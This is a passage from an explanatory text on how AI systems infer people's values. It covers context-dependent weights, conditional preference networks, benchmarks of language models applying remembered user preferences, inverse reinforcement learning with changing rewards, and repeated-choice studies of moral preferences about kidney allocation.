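The system learns the shared meanings from experts' comparisons of how well options serve each value. It learns the weights from a person's own comparisons, each labelled with its context. In the earlier example, a driver chooses between the city centre, which scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway, which scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver gives efficiency a weight of 0.9 and sustainability 0.1 on business trips, the city centre has the higher total, −1.82 against −2.01. If the driver weights the two values equally on leisure trips, the highway has the higher total, −1.65 against −1.90.

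Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had not tested the design when they published it. The design would also misrepresent the uHelp communities. If the shared meaning of fairness were balanced give and take, the supporters of older people would appear to care little about fairness, when they actually understand it differently.

### Rankings with conditions

Not every model needs numerical weights. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests several alternatives, including conditional preference networks, which record only rankings and the conditions under which they hold. To build one for Ruth, the observer lists the features of a meal, notes which rankings depend on which other features, and writes a rule for each case:

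- At lunch, she prefers salad to fries. At night, she prefers fries to salad.
- With salad, she prefers water to cola. With fries, she prefers cola to water.
- She always prefers fast delivery to slow.

Each rule applies when everything else is equal. To compare two meals, the observer looks for a chain of single changes from one to the other, each an improvement under one of the rules. At lunch, switching from fries with cola to salad with cola is one improvement, and switching from cola to water is another, so salad with water ranks above fries with cola if both arrive equally fast. If the salad is slow and the fries are fast, no chain connects the two meals in either direction, so the network does not rank them.

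This is more honest than making up a number, because the rules don't show how long Ruth would wait for a salad. But the app may have to choose one of the meals anyway. The basic version of the network also doesn't allow for noise, and Ruth orders fries at 12% of lunches, so an observer who fitted it to her orders would have to tolerate exceptions. The number of rules also grows quickly as conditions are added. If her choice of dish depended on three yes-or-no conditions, the network would need eight rules for that choice alone.

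### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also proposes a three-stage model of how people turn values into choices. A person first evaluates each option separately by each relevant value. She then commensurates these evaluations, which means she weighs the values against one another to rank the options. How she weighs them can depend on context. Finally, she uses the ranking to decide what to do.

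Suppose Ruth scores salad and fries for health and pleasure. At lunch she gives health three-quarters of the weight, and at night she gives pleasure three-quarters:

| Dish | Health | Pleasure | Total at lunch | Total at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Fries | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Salad is ahead by 2 at lunch and behind by 2 at night. If she decides by noisy rationality with β = 1, she chooses salad 88% of the time at lunch and 12% at night, as in the pooling example. She evaluates the two dishes the same way at both times, and only how she weighs those evaluations changes.

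Another explanation fits those orders equally well. Ruth might always weigh health and pleasure equally, but enjoy fries no more than salad at lunch and 8 points more at night. The app could test this by offering two dishes that she enjoys equally at any hour but that differ by 4 points in health. If her weights on health and pleasure change between lunch and night, she will pick the healthier dish 95% of the time at lunch and 73% at night. If only her enjoyment of fries changes, she will pick the healthier dish 88% of the time at both.

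The model is still a proposal, and the test requires measuring health and pleasure separately. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that decisions alone may reveal too little about how people evaluate options, and suggests using what language models have learned from text about concepts such as health or beauty.

Unlike a single utility function, it allows for cases where a person weighs her values and still cannot rank her options. For example, she may have to choose between staying in a democracy where she is at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be able to judge both options by each value and still be unable to say which is better overall.

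The model is also flexible enough to treat the attraction effect as a change in values. An observer could fit the data by supposing that health matters more to people whenever the £11 salad is on the menu. To rule this out, the observer has to decide which features of a setting can change someone's priorities and which only distort their choices. The observer can't infer this from the choices themselves, and the same is true of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

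### How finely to divide contexts

A model that lets weights depend on the time could give Ruth different values at 9:00 and 9:01. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider this unreasonable for a person. They recommend limiting the number of contexts that trigger different weights, by grouping similar contexts or using rules that people can read.

The amount of data also sets a limit. Suppose the app has 400 orders in which Ruth chose between salad and fries, spread evenly over the contexts. The last column shows the 95% margin of error for a context in which her true log-odds are 2:

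| Division | Contexts | Orders in each | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch or night | 2 | 200 | ±0.4 |
| Also by day of the week | 14 | About 29 | ±1.1 |
| Also by three kinds of weather, and alone or in company | 84 | About 5 | Often no finite estimate |

With only five orders in a context, there is a 53% chance that she chose salad every time, in which case the formula gives no finite answer.

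Statisticians often compromise by partial pooling. They estimate values separately for each context, then pull each estimate towards the average for all contexts, more strongly where there is less data. This works well when contexts are similar. But if Ruth behaves very differently in a rare context, such as dinner with a vegetarian friend, it pulls the estimate for that context towards her ordinary habits.

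More data would allow finer divisions, but they can still be too fine. If every order has its own context, the model becomes the greedy explanation again and predicts nothing about Ruth's next order.

Someone also has to decide when two situations count as the same context. Axies takes the context as given, and Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues admit that defining one is a significant challenge. They drew their value lists for Covid from the opinions of ordinary residents, so the lists may not suit healthcare workers, who lived through the same pandemic in a different role.

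### Remembered preferences in language models

AI assistants that remember their users face a similar problem. A stored note that Ruth likes salad omits the context in which that was true, so the assistant has to judge when the note applies. Two benchmarks from 2026 test this judgment.

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write formal messages on behalf of ten invented users. Each user's stored memory contained about 152 facts and preferences, of which five concerned style, such as a humorous tone, bold formatting or a nickname. The 39 tasks included resolving a tax discrepancy with an official and explaining a rental history to a tenant screening company. Three annotators judged whether each preference suited each task, and the benchmark includes only the cases on which they all agreed. Another language model then checked which preferences appeared in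 the messages, and it agreed with human judgements on 89% of a sample of 300.

The models recalled the preferences perfectly but often used them in tasks they didn't suit. For example, one message to a property insurance agent included the line "It's Rambo here!" The table shows how often four models used unsuitable and suitable preferences, before and after Yoon and colleagues instructed the models to use only preferences that suited the task.

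| Model | Unsuitable preferences used | Suitable preferences used | Unsuitable, with instruction | Suitable, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 89% | 13% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 88% | 41% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 88% | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 87% | 22% | 87% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models apply all preferences more or less strongly rather than selecting them by context. Their results only partly support this. Two of the ten models, GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, both used suitable preferences 87% of the time, but GPT-5.2 used unsuitable ones 41% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 74%. The instruction also made a large difference, especially for Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that some models can judge what is suitable but don't do so by default. All the tasks were formal and had clear answers, and the three annotators were co-authors of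 the paper.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models on preferences about content, such as food, films and activities. It used 1,227 pairs of situations built around 45 preferences. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and the same user request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. The situations differ in, for example, who the recommendation is for, how much time or money the user has, and how the user feels.

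For each pair, the models chose among four ready-made replies in one test and wrote their own in the other. Another language model judged whether each written reply used the preference and suited the situation. A model succeeded on a pair only if it got both situations right.

| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both situations | Used the preference in both written answers |
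|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

In one pair of situations that Lu and colleagues describe, a user who will drink only pour-over coffee made from single-origin beans asks what to buy at a market stall. The user has plenty of credit in one situation and only enough for the self-serve urn in the other. Claude Opus 5 picked the right reply from a list both times. When it wrote its own answer to the user who was short of credit, it advised skipping the urn and going to another shop later.

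Lu and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a remembered preference as a requirement and look for ways to satisfy it before checking whether it applies. A list of replies may help by showing that setting the preference aside is an option. Reducing the number of stored memories from 16 to 5 made little difference to the choices. Adding a stricter instruction, that a preference can be true without being applicable, raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate on written answers from 17.9% to 26.8%, but the model still used the preference in both situations 54% of the time.

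The scores for written answers exclude pairs in which the model hedged, for example by recommending one dish if the user was eating alone and another if they had company. Hedged pairs and invalid outputs together made up between 6% and 18% of the pairs, depending on the model. Hedging avoids the question in this test, because the prompt already describes the situation. In ordinary use, an app often has no information about whether Ruth is eating alone, so an answer that covers both cases may be the best it can give.

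## Inferring values that change over time

An app can learn what Ruth wants at lunch because lunchtime comes every day, but a particular period, such as last spring, doesn't come again. If she ordered less meat this spring than last spring, the app can't collect more orders from last spring to find out what she wanted then. It has to assume something about how values change to estimate how much her orders from one period reveal about another.

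### A changing reward fits any behaviour

When rewards are fixed, behaviour leaves the observer free to choose one number for each state, as Cao and colleagues proved. When rewards can change, the observer can choose one number for each state at every time step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, write out all the reward functions that fit a noisily rational person:

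rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a | s) − γE[νₜ₊₁(s′)] + νₜ(s)

Here πₜ is her policy at time t, and E averages over the possible next states s′. The function ν gives the total reward she can expect from each state onwards. It can be any function that is zero at the final step, when nothing more can happen.

Setting ν to zero everywhere gives the crude reward that Rawat and Rust described, which is the logarithm of each action's probability. This reward always fits the behaviour, and it changes whenever the behaviour does, even if the person's values stay the same.

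Suppose Ruth moves out of her flat on Wednesday and will have to throw away any food left in the fridge. As before, shopping is worth −1 to her, cooking 2 and a takeaway 0, with γ = 0.9. If the fridge is empty on Monday, she shops 65% of the time, because she could cook on Tuesday. If it is empty on Tuesday, she shops 27% of the time, because she won't be there to cook. Two readings of her behaviour fit equally well:

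| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that she shops | 65% | 27% |
| Reward for shopping over a takeaway, if ν is what she really expects | −1 | −1 |
| Reward for shopping over a takeaway, if ν is 0 | 0.63 | −1 |

On the second reading, Ruth enjoyed shopping on Monday and went off it overnight.

Comparisons between actions that lead to the same next state are not affected by this ambiguity, as was the case when Ruth's flatmate emptied the fridge. If a beef curry and a lentil curry have the same consequences, and Ruth goes from choosing beef 80% of the time to 50% while choosing as carefully as before, then beef's lead must have fallen from 1.39 to 0. But the observer has to estimate those percentages by grouping orders, so any useful method has to assume that rewards stay the same, or nearly the same, for a while.

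### Gradual drift

One option is to assume that rewards change slowly. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, developed a method for animals whose motives shift as they grow tired, full or curious. It describes the reward as a mixture of a few "goal maps", each of which gives a fixed reward to every place:

rₜ(s) = Σ αₖ(t) · uₖ(s)

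In this formula, uₖ(s) is the reward map k gives place s, and αₖ(t) is the weight on that map at time t. A thirsty mouse puts a large weight on a map that rewards the water spout. Each weight follows a random walk, so its value at each step is its previous value plus a small random change with variance σ². With 25 places, 50 time steps and two maps, the method estimates 150 numbers instead of 1,250.

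The algorithm starts with random maps and weights. It adjusts the maps to make the observed behaviour more probable, then adjusts the weights, and repeats. The random walk adds a penalty proportional to the square of each change in a weight, so a single jump of 1 is penalised ten times as much as ten steps of 0.1. The method would therefore suit Ruth's gradual move away from meat. If she had given up meat overnight after watching a documentary, the method would tend to spread the change over the weeks before and after. Ashwood and colleagues chose σ by checking which setting best predicted behaviour they had held back.

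In a simulated grid with a home square and a water square, the method recovered both maps and their changing weights from 160 trajectories, up to shifts and rescalings that don't affect behaviour. Ashwood and colleagues then applied it to recordings from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, in which mice moved in the dark through a maze with 63 branch points and 64 dead ends. Ten mice were thirsty and could find water at one dead end, while ten others were not thirsty. For the thirsty mice, the method found one map centred on the water and another centred on home. For one of the two groups, it also found a map that rewarded exploring.

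### As few switches as possible

Shehab and colleagues assume instead that rewards stay constant for long periods and change only occasionally. Their algorithm looks for the explanation with the fewest changes, working backwards from the end of the record:

1. It asks whether one fixed reward function could explain everything from a given time step to the end. The formula above turns this question into a set of linear equations, which a computer can either solve or show to have no solution.
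2. It finds the longest stretch that one reward function can explain, by repeatedly halving the range of possible starting points. This works because a reward function that fits a long stretch also fits any part of it.
3. It records a switch at the start of that stretch, along with the value of ν there.
4. It treats that point as the new end of the record and repeats the process until it reaches the beginning.

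If a single reward function can explain months 15 to 24 of Ruth's orders but not months 14 to 24, the algorithm puts a switch at the start of month 15. If another reward function explains months 1 to 14, the algorithm reports one switch and stops.

Shehab and colleagues prove that no other explanation has fewer switches than the one the algorithm finds. Each stretch reaches as far back as it can, so no other explanation can place its last switch earlier, and the same holds for every switch before that. The proof also implies that when several dates fit equally well, the algorithm reports the earliest. As usual, more than one reward function can still fit the behaviour within each stretch.

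They tested the algorithm on a simulated agent in a 25-square grid, whose rewards switched five times in 50 steps. Given the agent's exact action probabilities, it found all five switches every time. With probabilities estimated from a sample of runs, it needed an enormous number of them:

| Runs observed | Average number of switches found | Agreement with the true periods (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
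|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

The method needs so many runs because it estimates the probability of each action separately for every square at every time step. Every run also followed the same schedule of switches. Ruth lives through her two years only once, so an observer would have to group her orders by month and assume that nothing changes within a month. When data are limited, the algorithm misses real switches rather than detecting false ones, so finding no switches in one person's record would be weak evidence that her values had stayed the same.

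Allowing for changing rewards doesn't always predict behaviour better than assuming they are fixed. Shehab and colleagues took rewards learned in one grid and used them to predict behaviour in two altered grids. In the first, where barriers blocked some moves, the drift method did worse than a method that assumed a fixed reward, with an average log-likelihood of −1.355 against −1.324 (closer to zero is better). In the second, where some squares were hard to leave, it did better, at −1.278 against −1.328. A third method, which assumed the changing reward was always a mixture of a few unknown features, beat both in each grid. In the first grid, it came close to −1.250, the score obtained with the true reward.

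### Switching between hidden motives

Some changes in values reverse and recur. A mouse looks for water, goes home and later looks for water again, and Ruth may alternate between normal weeks and weeks of night shifts. In a switching model, a person moves among a few hidden states, or regimes, each with its own reward function. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) assume that the chance of moving to each regime depends only on the current regime.

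Their algorithm starts with a guess at each regime's rewards. It then estimates how likely each regime was at every step, refits each regime's rewards to the actions that probably belong to it, and updates the chances of switching between regimes. It repeats these updates until the estimates converge.

For example, suppose Ruth orders a takeaway on 20% of evenings in a normal regime and 90% in a night-shift regime, with a 5% chance of switching between them each day. If the observer is sure she was in the normal regime on Sunday, a takeaway on Monday raises the probability of the night-shift regime to 19%. Takeaways on the next three evenings raise it to 56%, 85% and 95%. With the switching model, the observer can attribute a run of takeaways to a period that will end and keep the estimate of what she wants in normal weeks, which isn't possible with a model that treats her choices as independent.

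Zhu and colleagues compared their method with dynamic IRL on the mice in the maze and on a simulated agent that sometimes gave up on its goal after hitting a barrier. Their method predicted behaviour better in both cases, and they conclude that motives change in steps rather than smoothly. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. They built the simulated agent to change in steps, and their method beat dynamic IRL in that simulation even when both assumed a single unchanging reward. Part of its advantage therefore came from fitting rewards better, rather than from assuming that motives change in steps.

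A mouse that has just drunk is less likely to look for water, so the chance of a switch can also depend on what happened earlier. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) accounts for this by including recent history in the current state. The number of states grows very quickly as more history is included. Tracking two positions in the 127-node maze takes 127², or 16,129, states.

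*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) avoids this with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of everything so far. At each step, the network gives the probability of each regime. The algorithm multiplies each probability by how well that regime's rewards explain the action the animal took, then uses the results to refit the rewards and retrain the network.

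The first simulated agent became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier. The chance was 15% after one collision, 30% after two, and so on up to 90%. The network's estimates followed this build-up of frustration, although it was not given the number of collisions. Zhu and colleagues' simpler model predicted the agent's moves almost as well, but recovered its rewards less accurately for the periods when the agent had given up.

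For the ten thirsty mice, Sheng and colleagues' model used three regimes, which they labelled water, home and explore. Its average log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, against −0.73 for the 2025 model that stores recent history. They chose three regimes partly because the maze had two obvious goals and partly to compare their results with earlier work. With more regimes, an observer could divide "explore" further, but could not tell from the data alone which division, if any, matches something in the mouse.

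Researchers disagree about whether to model these changes as abrupt switches. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, argue that several tendencies can be active at once, and describe behaviour as a mixture whose proportions vary smoothly. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, built a framework that allows both kinds of change. They found that mice hunting crickets switched among a small set of objectives during each trial, and they also tracked how the rewards of other mice changed as the animals learned a maze. The right assumption may therefore depend on the behaviour and how long it is observed.

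An inferred reward function can also change when values do not. Thirst changes what a mouse seeks without changing what it needs in general. *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions* (Yang, Gao and Chi, 2023) applied a related method to clinicians treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The method divides each patient's record into stages and learns a separate way of treating patients in each. It imitated the clinicians better than competing methods did. Yang and colleagues describe the clinicians' reward functions as evolving, but a doctor who treats septic shock more aggressively than a mild infection presumably wants the patient to survive in both cases. With a fuller description of the patient's condition, one fixed reward function might explain both treatments.

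### People who are still learning

Behaviour also changes when people get better at something. If Ruth is learning to cook, she may cook more each month because her meals turn out better, even though her desire for good food hasn't changed. An observer who assumes she already knows the best way to get what she wants will mistake her progress for a change in values.

Learning can help the observer, because people tend to repeat what worked. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, assume that a learner adjusts her behaviour after each action by

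change = learning rate × reward × (direction that makes the action more likely)

The observer infers the reward from the change in behaviour. Suppose Ruth is equally likely to cook or order in, and after one home-cooked meal her log-odds of cooking rise from 0 to 0.1. At 50%, the last term is 0.5, so if her learning rate is 0.1, the meal's reward was 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 2. If her learning rate is 0.2, the reward was 1. The observer therefore needs to know her learning rate, but can't infer it from her behaviour without knowing her rewards.

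The observer also has very little data for estimating her behaviour at each stage of learning. Sivakumar and colleagues group consecutive attempts and treat her behaviour as constant within each group. Larger groups reduce random error but mix older habits with newer ones, so the best size depends on how fast she is learning. The method worked in simple simulated navigation tasks where the agent learned by the rule the method assumes.

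Real learners are less predictable. *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning* models 31 mice as they learned to respond to images, and separates each change in their decision-making into a part that improves their expected reward and a random part. A similar model of Ruth would need to allow for evenings when she cooks less for no reason connected to how the last meal turned out.

### Giving old choices less weight

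A simpler approach is to give recent data more weight, without modelling how values change. *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2020) does this by updating its estimate of the reward in steps of constant size. Many algorithms shrink their steps as data accumulate, which makes the final estimate more precise but slow to adjust if the reward later changes suddenly.

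*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to training language models on human comparisons. It lets the scores in the Bradley-Terry model depend on time, and estimates the current scores by multiplying the penalty for each past comparison by a decay factor for every time step since the comparison was made. With a factor of 0.95, a comparison from 20 steps ago counts about a third as much as the latest one. The rest is direct preference optimisation, as described earlier.

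Suppose Ruth chooses dish A over dish B in 88% of 50 choices. Her preference then reverses, and she chooses A in only 12% of the next 20. An app that weighs all 70 choices equally estimates that she picks A 66% of the time, so it still recommends A. If the app instead weighs each choice 0.95 times as much as the next one, the last 20 choices carry about two-thirds of the total weight, and the estimate is 38%. The app now recommends B, but it still greatly underestimates her preference for B.

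Faster decay would bring the estimate closer to 12%, but it also throws away more data, which makes the estimate noisier if nothing has changed. The last two columns below show the standard error, the typical size of the random error, for someone who always chooses A 88% of the time:

| Decay per choice | Estimate after Ruth's reversal | Standard error with no change, 70 choices | Standard error with no change, 700 choices |
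|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 3.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.95 | 38% | 5.3 points | 5.2 points |
| 0.9 | 21% | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |

Without decay, ten times as much data cuts the error by two-thirds. With a decay of 0.95, the estimate is never more precise than one from 39 equally weighted choices, however long the record is.

Son and colleagues derive a decay factor that balances the two errors:

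decay = 1 − √(B / (d · T))

B is an upper limit on the total drift in preferences, d is the number of features that describe a reply, and T is the number of time steps. Quadrupling B changes a decay of 0.95 to 0.9. But the observer has to supply B, which is close to what she was trying to find out. The guarantee also improves slowly with more data. Halving the error bound takes about 16 times as many comparisons, whereas methods for fixed preferences need four times as many.

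They tested the method on a small language model, Llama 2 7B, with simulated changes in preference. In one test, answers to survey questions about global issues moved gradually from those typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The method ranked more than 60% of new pairs correctly, against around 55% for training that ignored time. Adding the date to each prompt made no meaningful difference. In other tests the preferences changed abruptly, and the method led by as much as 20 percentage points when the change was large and recent.

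The method also did as well as ordinary training when preferences stayed the same. This differs from the table above because Son and colleagues had much more data. They had 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 time steps, and a decay of 0.95 per step leaves the equivalent of almost 4,000 of them. An app with only 70 of Ruth's choices is more likely to lose accuracy by discounting the older ones.

The bigger drawback is that decay treats temporary and lasting changes alike. If Ruth made her last 20 choices during a month of night shifts, the 38% estimate has moved away from what she will want when the shifts end. A switching model could in principle return to its earlier estimate at that point, but a decaying average would need new choices to get back there.

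### Whether language models notice a change

AI assistants that talk with the same person for months need to do this kind of updating from conversation. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested how well they do it, after first measuring how often life events change people's preferences. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys, in which they rated 52 everyday preferences, such as those about food, work and risk. Each time, they also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again at the next survey. The full dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

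Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. By this measure, 17.5% of 470 events changed preferences (95% confidence interval: 13.2% to 21.9%), and the ratings that moved shifted by 3.64 points on average. The count does not subtract ordinary fluctuation in people's answers, so the events may have caused fewer changes than it suggests. Two weeks is also too short to show whether a change lasted.

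They used these figures to generate six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Some life events change a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. For example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct frameworks. Later, she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. The model has to choose, from five replies, the one that suits the user's current preferences. When a preference has changed, one of the other replies suits the old preference.

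The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores can fall below chance because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all got wrong without seeing the conversations. Most of the difficulty had little to do with change. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but by an average of only 2.7 percentage points. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked evenly among the wrong options.

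A smaller test with newer models gives clearer evidence about updating. For 200 questions about changed preferences, Li and colleagues kept only the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one that mentioned the event, and any that later expressed the new preference.

| What the model could read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| All six months of conversation | 28.5% | 63.5% |
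| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Notes that a note-taking agent built on the model wrote from the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant material didn't help, but stating the change did, so the models' main problem was inferring the change rather than finding the evidence. Gemini 4 Argon still did far better than GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that models differ widely in this ability.

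Search tools did not solve the problem either. When Li and colleagues replaced the full history with the ten passages that best matched the question by keyword, Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search found the conversation about the life event less often than a random selection would have. For example, a conversation about becoming a chief executive shares few words with a question about being respected or liked.

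People could usually infer these changes when Li and colleagues gave them the old preference and the user's account of the event. On 60 questions, a majority of three annotators picked the intended new preference 87% of the time. But the models had to find the old preference themselves, and they chose among full replies, whereas the annotators chose among short descriptions of preferences.

Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built *AlpsBench* from 2,500 real conversations between people and chatbots. One task gives a model a set of stored facts about a user and a new conversation, and asks it which facts to keep, add or modify. They found a limit to how well even the strongest models did this task. However, the new conversations are less natural than the originals because GPT-5.2 wrote them, although people checked them afterwards.

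Neither benchmark shows how readily an assistant should revise its beliefs about a real person. In *HorizonBench*, 59% of the questions concern a preference that has changed. In Li and colleagues' survey, more than four in five events did not change people's preferences by their measure. An assistant that assumed new preferences after every promotion or house move would do better on the benchmark's questions about changed preferences, but would often be wrong about the people surveyed.

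## Telling a change of values from noise

If Ruth picks the beef curry on Monday and the lentil curry on Wednesday, from the same menu at the same hour, her values have probably not changed. Algorithms that track changing preferences have to estimate how much of this variation to ignore. Researchers can measure this variation more directly by asking the same person the same question several times. Two recent studies did this with the moral question of which of two patients should receive a kidney.

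### Repeated choices between kidney patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two invented patients should have priority for the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, the time already spent waiting and any past violent crimes. The study had five sessions about 45 hours apart, each with 60 pairs of patients and lasting about 22 minutes. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. Of the 404, 132 completed all five.

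Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the features and the patients' positions each time to make the repeats harder to recognise. In one of the easiest pairs, one patient would gain five more years of life, but the remaining seven features all favoured the other patient. In one of the hardest, each patient had four features in their favour. One had waited longer and had no criminal record, for example, while the other had more children and more years to gain.

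Response stability measures how consistently a person answers a repeated pair:

response stability = times she gave her more common answer / times she saw the pair

Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten scores 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, but a person who tossed a coin each time would average about 66% if the choice appeared six times, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

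Model stability measures whether the rule behind her choices stays the same. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session's 60 choices, with a weight for each feature. They then used the models from two sessions to predict her choices on 10,000 random pairs:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 85% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.7.

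### How often people changed their answers

On average, people went against their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often on harder pairs. People whose choices seemed to depend on many features also gave less stable answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes were more than random noise, because they were related to how people made their decisions.

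But fixed values could produce a similar pattern. Under the noisy-rationality formula, a person goes against her usual answer about 6% of the time if she rates one patient 2.75 higher than the other, and about 20% of the time if the gap is 1.39. Harder pairs have smaller gaps, so her answers to them change more often even if her values stay the same. Noise can also make a simple rule look complicated. If someone cares only about years of life but often answers carelessly, the fitted model will give some weight to features she ignores.

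Model stability provides better evidence of real change. It fell as the time between sessions grew. Independent errors would make two sessions' models disagree equally often whether the sessions were two days apart or eight, so something seems to have carried over from one session to the next. The effect is weak, however, with a correlation of −0.12, so the time between sessions accounts for only about 1% of the variation in model stability.

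Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier, smaller version with up to ten sessions over two weeks, reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They analysed the answers of 19 people in one study and 52 in another. In the larger study, people went against their usual answer at most about 1% of the time on uncontroversial pairs and 12% to 14% of the time on controversial ones. Five of the 52 never changed an answer.

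Haste doesn't seem to explain these changes. People had to confirm each choice or go back, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On one controversial pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answer.

Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much models from different sessions would disagree if nobody's values changed. A model fitted to sixty choices only approximates a person's rule, so even a perfectly consistent person would get a slightly different model each time. They simulated people who followed a fixed list of criteria, giving the kidney to the patient who had waited longer, breaking ties by the number of elderly dependents, and so on. In the larger study, models of these simulated people agreed across sessions on 89% of pairs, and models of real people agreed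 on 80%. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's models could therefore come from too little data.

They take the remaining gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the simulated people never made mistakes. Someone who applied one rule with occasional errors would also score below 89%, so a fairer comparison would use simulated people who keep the same weights but choose as noisily as the participants do.

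### Four kinds of participant

Keswani and colleagues divided their participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They began with fairly simple rules, which became simpler |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They began with more complex rules, which also became simpler |
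| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They used many features, and the weights kept shifting |

The shifting weights in the last group are hard to interpret. Keswani and colleagues measure the shift by summing the squared changes in estimated weights from one session to the next. This total can never fall, so it would also grow for someone whose true weights stayed the same but whose noisy answers gave a different estimate each time.

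The instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate neural network for each person on 80% of their choices and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. They also trained GPT-2, an older language model, on everyone's choices together. Its error rate differed by 5 points between those two groups, but it made more errors than the individual networks in every group. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because no model can consistently predict a person who answers the same question differently each time it is asked.

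A second test is more informative about change. Keswani and colleagues trained a network on one session and checked its predictions on later ones. In three of the four sessions they trained on, errors for the least stable group increased with the number of choices since training. Constant noise would cause frequent errors but not this increase. The increase was small, though. In their regressions, a fourfold rise in the number of choices since training added at most about 3 percentage points to the error rate.

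### Fatigue or a settled view

The 196 people whose answers were stable came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues measure this with entropy, which is high when many features share the weight and low when one dominates:

entropy = −Σ wₖ · ln(wₖ)

Here wₖ is feature k's share of the total weight. Suppose in the first session, a participant gives 40% of the weight to years of life gained, 30% to children, 20% to waiting time and 10% to criminal record. The entropy is 1.28. By her last session, she gives 80% to years of life and 10% each to children and waiting time, and the entropy is 0.64.

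She may be tired after deciding about hundreds of patients, and look only at years of life to save effort, although she still believes the other features matter. An AI system that allocates kidneys on her behalf should then learn from her earlier, more careful choices. Or she may have worked out what she thinks. Keswani and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often form preferences while making choices, starting with complicated rules and simplifying them as they go. In that case, the system should learn from her later choices.

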